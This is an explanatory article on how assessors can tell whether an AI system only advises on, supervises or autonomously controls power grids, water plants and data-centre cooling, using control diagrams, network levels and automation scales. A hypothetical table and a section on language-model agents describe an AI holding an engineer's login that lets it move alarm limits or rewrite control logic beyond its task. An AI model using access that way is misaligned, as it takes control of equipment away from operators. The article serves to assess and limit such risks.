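# Deciding when an AI system is in control of physical infrastructure

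## What controlling a plant, a power grid or a fleet involves

Power grids, refineries, waterworks, pipelines, railways and ports all run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. The companies that run this infrastructure and their vendors have been adding artificial intelligence to it. Some of these AI systems forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity or warn weeks ahead that a generator is likely to fail. Others recommend actions to the operator, the person in the control room, and some take those actions themselves. The same software can advise at one site and control the operation at another, depending on its connections to the equipment and on what the people around it can do and actually do.

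### The control loop

A water company might use a pump to keep the water in a tank 3 metres deep while customers draw from it. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer near the pump. The controller compares the reading with the 3-metre target, called the setpoint, and uses the difference to calculate how fast the pump should run. It speeds the pump up if the depth is 2.8 metres and slows it down if the depth is 3.1 metres. The sensor then measures the new level and the cycle, called a control loop, repeats. The pump is the loop's actuator, the part that physically changes the process. In other loops the actuator is a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker.

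The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three ways of running equipment. In closed-loop control, as with the tank, the measured result feeds back into the next command. In open-loop control, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, like a pump that runs from six to eight every morning. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

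Nobody approves each change of pump speed in a closed loop. People influence it mainly through the setpoint. An operator who types 2.5 instead of 3 changes what the pump will do for the rest of the day, and any software that can write to the setpoint can do the same. One loop can also set the target for another. For example, a slower loop that tracks pressure across the whole town can calculate the target for the tank. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

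The local controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program for one machine or process. In a small installation it may run with little human involvement and no control room. Larger operations add a supervisory system, which collects readings from many local controllers and sends them setpoints. Within a single plant this is usually a distributed control system. For equipment spread over a region, such as a pipeline or a railway, it is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, whose central server might poll its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators oversee the supervisory system from a control room, where screens show the state of the process and let them give commands and change setpoints.

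Supervisory systems can issue commands as well as relay them. In NIST's example of a rail network, the SCADA system relays the operators' commands to the track sections and also issues its own, such as stopping a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train. NIST also describes a system in which the sensors have no connection to any actuator, so a person has to act on the readings. When a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, someone in the control centre switches on a second air conditioner. Software that reads the sensor and recommends the second air conditioner still depends on that person to switch it on, unless the software is itself connected to the switch.

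### Why safety systems stand apart

If the level sensor sticks at 2.8 metres, the controller will keep the pump running fast until the tank overflows, even though it is working exactly as its programmers intended. An overflow is a nuisance if the tank holds water, but it could kill people if the tank holds petrol. The usual remedy is a separate switch near the top of the tank that shares nothing with the control system and cuts power to the pump, whatever the controller commands.

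Process plants build this idea into a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers keep it separate from the ordinary control system because a failure of that system is one of the main events it exists to catch. If both relied on the same sensor or computer, one fault could disable both. Engineers traditionally gave the safety system no network connection to the rest of the plant. NIST notes that some newer products combine control and safety, which lets the safety side share its data, although the safety part must still meet the same international standard.

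An AI model that chooses pump speeds beneath an independent cut-off can waste energy or empty the tank, but the cut-off still limits the harm it can do. That limit is lost if the model can change the cut-off or replaces it.

### Automatic action before AI

Safety systems act without asking anyone, and so does much of the power grid. A protective relay is a device that disconnects a power line when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance:

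$$Z = V / I$$

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance $Z$, the ratio of voltage to current, drops. If $Z$ stays within a preset range for a preset time, the relay opens the circuit breakers. Relays can trip in less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout. That is too fast for an operator to approve the decision first.

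One such decision can lead to a widespread blackout, as the same inquiry shows. At 16:05:57 that afternoon, a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line in Ohio. The line had no fault, but it was carrying far too much current at low voltage, which produced the same impedance as a distant short circuit. The Task Force said the relay "operated as it was designed to do". Other lines then took up the load and tripped in turn. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade of this kind once it has started. Relays made the blackout spread faster, but they also saved equipment from damage, and some areas they cut off from the unstable grid kept their power.

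Automatic generation control works more slowly and more gently. A grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, explains the task with pumps and tanks much like the one above. Generators are the pumps, customers draw the water, and the grid's frequency is the level, with a setpoint that is normally 60 hertz. When frequency drops, devices called governors raise the output of individual generators within seconds, independently of any operator. Software then restores the balance over the following minutes. It typically collects data every two to six seconds and calculates how far its area is out of balance, a quantity called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is

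$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled flows of power out of the area, in megawatts, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequencies. $B$, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, expresses how much the area must help correct deviations in frequency. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, the frequency is 60.01 hertz and $B$ is −50. The first term is −10, and subtracting the second, −5, leaves an error of −5 megawatts, so the area should be generating 5 megawatts more. The software corrects such errors by sending generators new setpoints or signals to raise or lower their output. Operators watch the error and make further adjustments by hand, but they do not approve each signal. Before utilities had such software, staff adjusted one designated generating unit manually.

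Leaving a task to people can also cause failures, because they may act too slowly. On 28 April 2025 voltage rose quickly across the Spanish grid, and generators began to disconnect themselves. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which presents the findings of an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators, puts the first large loss of generation at 12:32:57 and the second at 12:33:16. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The grid had coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, but operators connected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel did not single out manual switching among the several causes, but it did recommend automating the reactors, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of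 a Blackout* reports.

Machines already act without human approval, and on a power grid this is often safer than waiting for it. If automatic action were the only test of control, every protective relay would raise the same concern as an AI system that runs a refinery.

### What a learned model adds

The word "AI" does not mark the difference either, because it can cover conventional control programs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies, defines AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the rule-based programs that have long run on PLCs. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because these raise harder safety and security questions.

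An engineer who sets a relay can say in advance what it will do at any voltage and current. The developers of a learned model choose the data and the training method, and training produces the rule. Many trained models always return the same output for the same input, although developers usually build some randomness into language models. But even when the output is repeatable, nobody specified the model's response to each situation beforehand, and tests can cover only some of the situations that will arise in a plant. CISA warns that a model may also lose accuracy when conditions move away from its training data, for instance after a change in the production process, a problem engineers call drift. When a model makes an error, its developers may struggle to find out why.

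The relay on the Sammis-Star line also did something nobody wanted. A fully specified rule can still be wrong for a situation nobody foresaw. But investigators could trace the trip to two measured quantities and a setting. With a large neural network, investigators may find no explanation that short, and engineers may have no single setting to correct. The difference is one of degree, but it is large in practice.

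A learned model could also make a wider range of decisions. A relay either trips or doesn't, and automatic generation control moves generators up or down according to a formula. A learned model could weigh hundreds of measurements and choose setpoints for a whole plant at once, trading fuel cost against wear or output. CISA expects vendors to sell devices whose AI can engineer and modify control, and it gives advice for cases where AI updates the control logic itself. Such a system changes the rules the control loops follow as well as their targets. Most of the uses CISA lists are more modest, such as spotting anomalies, predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

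### Advice, supervised automation and autonomous control

An AI system gives *advice* when its output reaches the equipment only if a person approves it or carries it out. At the water tank, the system might propose a lower level overnight, and the operator enters the new setpoint or ignores the proposal. In *supervised automation*, the AI enters the setpoint itself while a person watches and can stop or override it in time. In *autonomous control*, the AI acts without anyone watching who could stop it in time.

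A system can meet the last definition even with an operator in the control room. If a bad command would make the tank overflow in twenty seconds and the alarm takes a minute to appear, the operator finds out too late to prevent it. By the same standard, an ordinary relay acts autonomously. Automatic generation control is closer to supervised automation, because operators follow the error and can correct it over minutes.

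CISA makes a simpler distinction between "passive" AI, whose recommendations can go through the company's normal procedure for approving changes, and "active" AI, which influences control directly. It advises companies to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The distinction is sound but incomplete, because it puts a system that an operator can easily halt in the same class as one that nobody can halt.

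Three questions separate the categories more finely: can the system act on the equipment, can a person stop it in time, and does that person really decide? A system that cannot act is formally giving advice. One that can act is supervised automation if a person has time to stop it, and autonomous control otherwise. The third question matters for both advice and supervised automation, because an operator may have the right to refuse but never use it. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill to run equipment without it. Where that has happened, the company may still call the system advisory even though the model in effect makes the decisions. The questions apply to each function separately, since one product may forecast demand, recommend setpoints and shut down a pump.

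An AI system's role affects how a company staffs its control room. Its advice is of no use on a shift when nobody is qualified to judge it. Supervised automation needs someone who is free to watch it, and autonomous control needs a simpler system or a person to take over when the AI fails. Certification is harder for a system that performs a safety function than for one that only forecasts, and CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands. Legal duties can also depend on what the system does and who can overrule it.

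Whether an AI system is in control perhaps matters most to the people involved when blame is assigned after an accident. CISA holds that humans remain responsible for functional safety, and it urges companies to settle roles beforehand so that liability is clear if something goes wrong. This principle doesn't specify which humans are responsible. If an operator approved a bad recommendation with the time and information to reject it, an investigation can reasonably start with that approval. If the command took effect before anyone could have stopped it, the people to question are those who connected the system to the equipment, set its limits and decided how many staff would watch it.

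## Tracing how the AI's output reaches the equipment

To find out whether an AI system can act on the equipment, an assessor can work backwards from the equipment to the software. Product descriptions are little help, because "optimises pumping" could mean a weekly email or a program that starts and stops pumps all night.

The first step is to list every physical action the AI can influence, in words an operator would use, such as "raise the tank's target depth", "start the second pump" or "move the high-level alarm". The list includes everything the software's connections and permissions allow, even actions nobody plans to use. For each action, the assessor finds out who or what issues the command, what checks it, who can refuse it, and what happens if nobody responds.

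Suppose a water utility connects an AI model to the tank described earlier. The result might look like this:

| Action | Who or what issues the command | What checks it | Who can refuse it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target depth overnight | The AI model | The pump controller, which rejects targets outside 2 to 3.5 metres | The operator, by switching the AI off | The new target takes effect |
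| Start the second pump | The operator, on the AI's recommendation | The operator | The operator | The pump stays off |
| Move the high-level alarm | Any account with engineering permissions, including the AI's | Nothing | Nobody, until someone notices | The alarm moves |

The model sets the overnight depth by itself and only advises on the second pump. The last row, which is easy to miss, shows that the model can also change the alarm. The utility never asked it to do this, but whoever set up its account copied an engineer's permissions.

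### Drawing the control structure

A table like this gets hard to follow once several controllers share the same equipment. The control structure diagram suits this problem. It comes from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas build the diagram from controllers, the processes they control, commands, feedback, and any other information that passes between components. Components with more authority are higher on the page, so commands go down and feedback comes up. Horizontal arrows can show information that is neither. An example in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) has a human operator at the top, automated controllers below, and a turbine and pump at the bottom.

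Leveson and Thomas start with a rough diagram and add detail. In their worked example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, the flight crew is at the top, an automatic brake controller is in the middle and the brakes are at the bottom. They then give each controller responsibilities. For instance, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, and the crew has to monitor the braking and take over if the brake controller malfunctions. To take over, the crew needs commands to switch the brake controller off and to brake by hand, which the diagram shows as an arrow that goes around the automation. The crew also needs feedback that shows when the brake controller is faulty.

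The same steps expose weak supervision of an AI system. If the utility makes its operators responsible for overriding a bad target depth, the diagram needs an arrow down for the override and an arrow up for the actual depth. If either arrow is missing, the operators can't do that job. The depth reading should come from a sensor whose data doesn't pass through the AI, or the operators will have nothing to check the AI against.

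Each arrow in the diagram gets a specific label, such as "open/close valves" rather than "command". Arrows show information rather than wiring, so a setpoint that travels from a cloud server through a dozen network devices is one arrow. Leveson and Thomas look for four ways each command could lead to harm: it isn't given; it is given when it shouldn't be; it is given too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Checking for these helps complete the list of actions, because people who describe what an AI can do tend to forget what it can fail to do. For example, a model that lowers the tank's water level overnight to save money and refills it an hour late could leave the town short of water at breakfast.

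Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it. For Leveson and Thomas, control involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and typically supervision too. They tell beginners that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results much, because a later step will find the same hazards anyway. That is reasonable if the aim is to find hazards. The method needs adjusting if the aim is to decide whether an AI advises or controls, because labelling its output "other information" can settle that question by accident. It is safer to follow every arrow that leaves the AI, whatever its label, until it reaches the equipment or a person who can decline to pass the output on.

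### Where the software sits on the network

Because the diagram leaves out the wiring, the assessor has to compare it with the actual network, in case there is a connection that nobody drew. Engineers often describe plant networks with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the equipment at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partner agencies use it in their December 2025 guidance to sort examples of AI:

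| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process, including operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
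| 3 | Supervisory systems for the whole site, including stores of past readings | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and business data together |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The level shows where the software runs, not how dangerous it is. An anomaly detector at level 1 may only light a lamp, while a model on a business network or in a vendor's cloud can run the plant if it has permission to write setpoints at level 2.

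The direction of data flow matters more. CISA recommends "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. If the hardware lets traffic flow only outwards, the AI's output can return only through a person or some other connection. This is about the strongest evidence an assessor can get that the AI only advises, provided the assessor has looked for other connections. CISA notes that some devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and suggests asking vendors whether their products can run without it.

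CISA's distinction between passive AI, which only makes recommendations, and active AI also depends on this path. For active systems, the guidance recommends safeguards that belong on the diagram. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA proposes using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. It also recommends that companies set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI control. The guidance is voluntary, so an assessor has to confirm at the site that each safeguard is in place.

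The agencies' warning against using language models for safety decisions extends beyond active systems. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, giving operators plausible but false information. The second reason applies even when a person takes the final action. For example, a chatbot with no connection to a relief valve could wrongly report that the valve is fit for service, and an operator who believes the report may keep the plant running when it should be shut down.

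### Paths that are easy to misjudge

Even an AI output as seemingly harmless as a demand forecast can control equipment. Some utilities might feed forecasts into dispatch software, which decides which generators run and at what output. Suppose the software automatically starts an extra unit whenever the forecast exceeds 850 megawatts, and the model forecasts 900 megawatts for six in the evening. The forecast then starts a generator without anyone's approval. An STPA diagram would probably show the forecast as information, since the dispatch software issues the command. But the assessor should treat the model and the dispatch software as one system, because the forecast reaches the equipment without passing through a person. The forecast is advice only if a person reviews the schedule and can change it before it takes effect.

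The effect of a forecast error on customers depends on what can correct it before it reaches them. Automatic generation control can correct a small error within minutes, but it works mostly with generators that are already running. A forecast that is 300 megawatts too low may leave too few generators running to cover the shortfall.

When software displays a recommendation with a countdown, it may carry out the action at zero unless someone cancels, or it may let the recommendation lapse. These systems are easy to confuse because their screens can look almost identical, but if the control room is empty, the AI runs the plant only in the first case. One way to tell them apart is to ask what equipment would move if the operator left for twenty minutes. An action that executes by default is autonomous control unless someone is watching and the countdown gives them enough time to judge it, in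 which case it is supervised automation.

Calling an AI's output a "recommendation" is weak evidence that a person must approve it, even without a timer. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned system that gave "setpoint recommendations" to the cooling plants of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the system chose an action and sent it to the building management system, which ran safety checks, sometimes modified the action, and passed it to the equipment. The published algorithm has no step for human approval.

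When an operator only retypes the AI's numbers, it isn't obvious what the operator adds. Formally the AI is giving advice, and this arrangement has some value because nothing happens while the operator is away. Whether operators really weigh the numbers depends on their behaviour, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong, is a known problem. Tracing the path can still identify some cases where they can't. An operator with independent readings and permission to enter a different number can refuse the AI's figure. If the company's procedure requires operators to enter whatever figure the AI displays, they can't refuse, and the assessor should draw them as part of the connection between the AI and the equipment.

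A language-model agent with an engineer's login is harder to place on the diagram, because it has no fixed list of outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, writes that agents carry out actions towards a goal "rather than simply providing advice or outputs". A utility might deploy an agent only to summarise maintenance records, but with an engineer's login it can do anything the engineer can, which may include rewriting control logic and changing alarm limits. It may even sit above the operators, since engineers often set the limits within which operators work.

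A restriction outside the agent changes the path from its output to the equipment. Examples are an account that can only read, or a control system that refuses any change until a second person approves it. Telling the agent to ask before it acts leaves the path as it was, because the login still works if the agent doesn't ask. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including CISA and the NSA ask for similar limits, including strict privilege controls and low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they also ask for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets. An agent that holds a full engineering login on a live plant would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

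CISA's guidance on operational technology recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If the AI changes an alarm limit under an engineer's account, an assessor who relies on the log will wrongly conclude that the engineer made the change.

### Google's data centre cooling

Google's cooling project has been on both sides of the line between advice and automation. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to find more efficient settings. The networks predicted a measure called power usage effectiveness:

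$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy used by the building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}$$

DeepMind trained neural networks to predict the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of Google's data centres, which is the ratio of total building energy to the energy used by computing equipment. The ideal PUE is 1, and anything above it is overhead. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits. In a live test, the team switched the recommendations on and off, and DeepMind reported that cooling used 40% less energy with them on, which reduced overhead by 15%. At this stage the system was advisory, because operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

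The famous 40% figure is not very secure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The same paper treats a 17.9% cost saving at Google's data centres as rigorously documented, but that saving came from model predictive control, a different technique that uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead.

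By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how a cloud-based system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions that would break its safety constraints or in which it has low confidence, and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints and then carries them out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's ordinary rules. If the AI violates the safety constraints, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

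Google made the change because operators had told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted similar savings without the manual work. Measured in energy per unit of cooling, the new system improved on past performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. These figures can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016, because the baselines differ and Google had confined the new system to a narrower range of settings.

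On an STPA diagram, the operators moved from inside the control path to above it. In 2016 nothing changed unless they responded, but in 2018 a command took effect once the local system had checked it. The 2018 arrangement is supervised automation if someone was watching who could step in soon enough. Gamble and Gao write that operators are "always in control", which describes their authority accurately, but they don't report how quickly a bad command could do damage or how quickly an operator would notice. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal, which suggests that operators could not always predict what the system would do.

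The checks deserve as much attention as the operators, and the two trials that Luo and colleagues ran with a similar algorithm show how such checks can work. Their system chose 12 settings on the basis of 50 measurements. It had to obey 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which it could guarantee. Another 24 constraints applied to what happened in the plant afterwards, such as temperatures, and those it could only predict. It kept an action only if

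$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, $\alpha$ sets how cautious the system is, and $u$ is the limit. With a limit of 10 degrees and $\alpha$ set to 1, a predicted 9.5 degrees passes if the disagreement is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.8. This is a sensible safeguard, but it isn't independent, because the networks that help to choose the action also judge whether it is safe. If they all make the same mistake, $\sigma$ is small and the bad action goes through. The building management system's own checks offer some protection against that, as long as they don't rely on the same faulty sensor.

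Facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they also struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance, and their constraints sometimes combined to leave no permitted action. The system saved 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites, compared with conventional controllers that engineers had already tuned. During the trials, engineers made several changes to the software that turned the AI's choices into equipment commands, so a diagram of that path drawn in the first month might have been wrong by the third.

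Other companies have since used AI to control cooling. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has used AI to optimise airflow since 2021, with 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average at one pilot region. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) describes closed-loop control of air-cooling units in a large working data centre, which saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments without breaking any safety or operational constraint. NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026 of AI that adjusts cooling dynamically, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. The reported savings are good evidence that learned control can save energy, but they don't show who could have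 refused the AI's commands.

Companies still deploy advisory products. In October 2026 the data centre company Aligned was deploying Prism, a set of AI agents from the vendor Phaidra, across its sites as a "read-only intelligence layer" (Salivio, 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*). Prism uses data from the building and power systems to look for early signs of trouble and gives operators guidance in ordinary language. If the connection itself prevents Prism from writing to the equipment, Prism can only advise, but if "read-only" is only a software setting, the assessor needs to know who can change it.

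## Placing the system on a scale of automation

Once an assessor knows how an AI system's output reaches the equipment, they usually place the system on a published scale so that regulators, insurers and other companies can compare it with other systems. These scales measure different things, so the same system can rank near the bottom of one and in the middle of another.

Suppose a utility gives its control room an AI assistant for switching, which means opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute power. A line with a limit of 400 megawatts is carrying 430. The assistant reads the grid's measurements, simulates several remedies, and proposes closing one breaker and opening another, which should bring the flow down to 370. If the operator presses "approve", the assistant sends both commands in the right order. If the operator does nothing, the breakers stay as they are. The assistant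 is giving advice in the sense used so far, even though it operates the breakers itself once it has approval.

### How much of the decision the machine takes

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely, and described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Their original table runs to three pages, so most later writers use a condensed version like this one:

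| Level | What the computer does | The overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the switching alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every plan that would relieve the line |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one plan, and the operator carries it out or doesn't |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "approve" and the software moves the breakers |
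| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The plan runs after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The breakers move and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator has to look in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports the actions it ranks as important |
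| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The software switches the grid whatever the operator does |

The assistant is at level 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to an assessor, because from level 6 upwards the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

Above that step the scale is less helpful. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the computer tells the person, which is only loosely related to whether the person can still prevent harm. If software at level 7 starts to drain a reservoir that takes six hours to empty, the operator has plenty of time to reverse it. A veto at level 6 is worthless if the operator has only two seconds to use it. In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, the computer at level 6 informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but the condensed version allows only a restricted time. An assessor who uses the condensed version can easily miss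 that the original level 6 was a stronger safeguard.

A single number also doesn't show how the operator learns about the problem. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the approach in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* because they wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They rate each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

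The grid assistant gathers and analyses information almost entirely by itself. Choosing the action is about halfway between manual and fully automatic, because the assistant picks a plan and the operator makes the final decision. Carrying out the plan is almost fully automatic once the operator approves it. At a second, hypothetical utility, operators read the measurements themselves, run their own simulation and then compare their plan with the assistant's. Both utilities are at level 5 on the older scale, but operators at the first see the grid only through the assistant's analysis, so they have much less basis for refusing a plan. Rating each function separately shows this difference. However, "about halfway" is a judgement, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about it.

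### What "autonomous" means

The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning, though vendors and regulators often use it as if it did. The strictest common definition is in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Under this standard, a system is autonomous if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system subject to such constraints is heteronomous (roughly, "governed from outside"). A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions.

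By this definition, almost nothing in a power grid or a refinery is autonomous. Google's 2018 cooling system chose its own settings every five minutes, but it couldn't choose a goal other than saving energy, so it would have counted as automated rather than autonomous even with no operators present.

The standard also grades automation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the grades as follows:

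- No automation: the operator does all the controlling.
- Assistance: the operator gets help from the system.
- Partial automation: the system handles some sub-functions alone, but an external agent still controls it as a whole.
- Conditional automation: the system keeps up a specific task over a sustained period, while an external agent stands by in case it has to step in.
- High automation: the system completes parts of its mission with no help from outside.
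- Full automation: the system can complete the whole mission that way.

Even full automation is still less than autonomy in the standard's sense, because a system that can complete its whole mission may be unable to change it. The "external agent" need not be a person, since *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* points out that a simple rule-based program can supervise the system. An assessor who reads "conditional automation" in a vendor's documents should therefore find out whether the agent ready to take over is an operator or software.

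The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "autonomy" much more loosely. It defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and its recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A note to ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system uses almost the same phrase, but with "automation" in place of "autonomy". The difference matters when a company answers a questionnaire, because the grid assistant has some autonomy under the Act, since it produces its plans without human involvement, but none under the standard. The Act's definition doesn't specify how many levels there are or where one ends.

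The EU's new machinery rules define autonomy differently from ISO/IEC. Under those rules, mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, compares the two definitions in its entry *autonomous systems*. It objects that under the EU definition, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

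A footnote in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes automation from autonomy by whether the system's behavior was learned. Automated systems follow predefined rules, like those that shut a reactor down when a measurement exceeds its limit. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines both when to act and what to do. By this test, Google's cooling system is autonomous and a protective relay is not. A test based on whether anyone can intervene before the action takes effect may reverse those classifications, because nobody can stop the relay in time, while an attentive operator might be able to stop the cooling system. A company can therefore truthfully describe the same product as "autonomous" on one form and "not autonomous" on another, so an assessor should always check which definition was used.

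### Scales for industry

The NRC plan also contains a scale, which the agency calls "notional". It has five levels:

- Level 0: the plant uses no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: algorithms make recommendations that could affect these things, and a person vets them and carries them out.
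- Level 3, operation: algorithms make such decisions and conduct operations under human oversight.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: the algorithm is responsible for operation and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

Levels 1 and 2 differ in what is at stake, whereas levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in what people do. Mixing the two criteria makes sense for an agency that has to decide how to use its reviewers' time, and according to the plan, higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny. But level 1 doesn't measure human control, since a program that handles invoices all night with nobody watching would belong there.

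The NRC published a newer AI plan in September 2025 and held a public workshop in September 2026 on technical and regulatory considerations for AI across the nuclear sector.

For process plants such as refineries and chemical works, the automation company ABB has proposed six levels of automation, similar to those for cars. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 the system assists with subtasks or controls them, and people enter the setpoints, as with the pump controller on a water tank. At level 2 the system occasionally runs by itself, and people specify what they want it to achieve. At level 3 it handles certain situations and raises an alert when there is a problem, and people confirm its proposed solutions or act as the fallback. At level 4 it has full control in certain situations, and people may still supervise. At level 5 it has full control in all situations, and the plant may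 be empty.

Level 3 of ABB's scale is a problem for an assessor because it covers two different arrangements. In one, a person confirms each solution and can prevent an action by doing nothing, so the system only gives advice. In the other, the person acts as the fallback and has to notice the trouble and intervene, which is supervised automation at best.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat exactly this difference as the crucial one. They propose four oversight modes for critical infrastructure, based on earlier literature and ISO's work on safety and controllability:

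| Mode | What people do | Where it suits, according to Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing routinely; designers build in safety constraints and a fallback | Balancing a grid's load within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or override if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
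| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

The last mode, "human in command", doesn't really belong in a sequence with the others. People set the goals and limits of nearly every industrial system, including those that run with nobody in the loop, so this mode usually applies alongside another. Sharma and Pursiainen say that a company may need several modes at once and may have to switch between them. They present the scheme as an argument about good governance and don't test it on operating companies. The third column is therefore a recommendation. An assessor who reads it as a description could conclude that a network's switching software has a human in the loop when Sharma and Pursiainen only say that it should.

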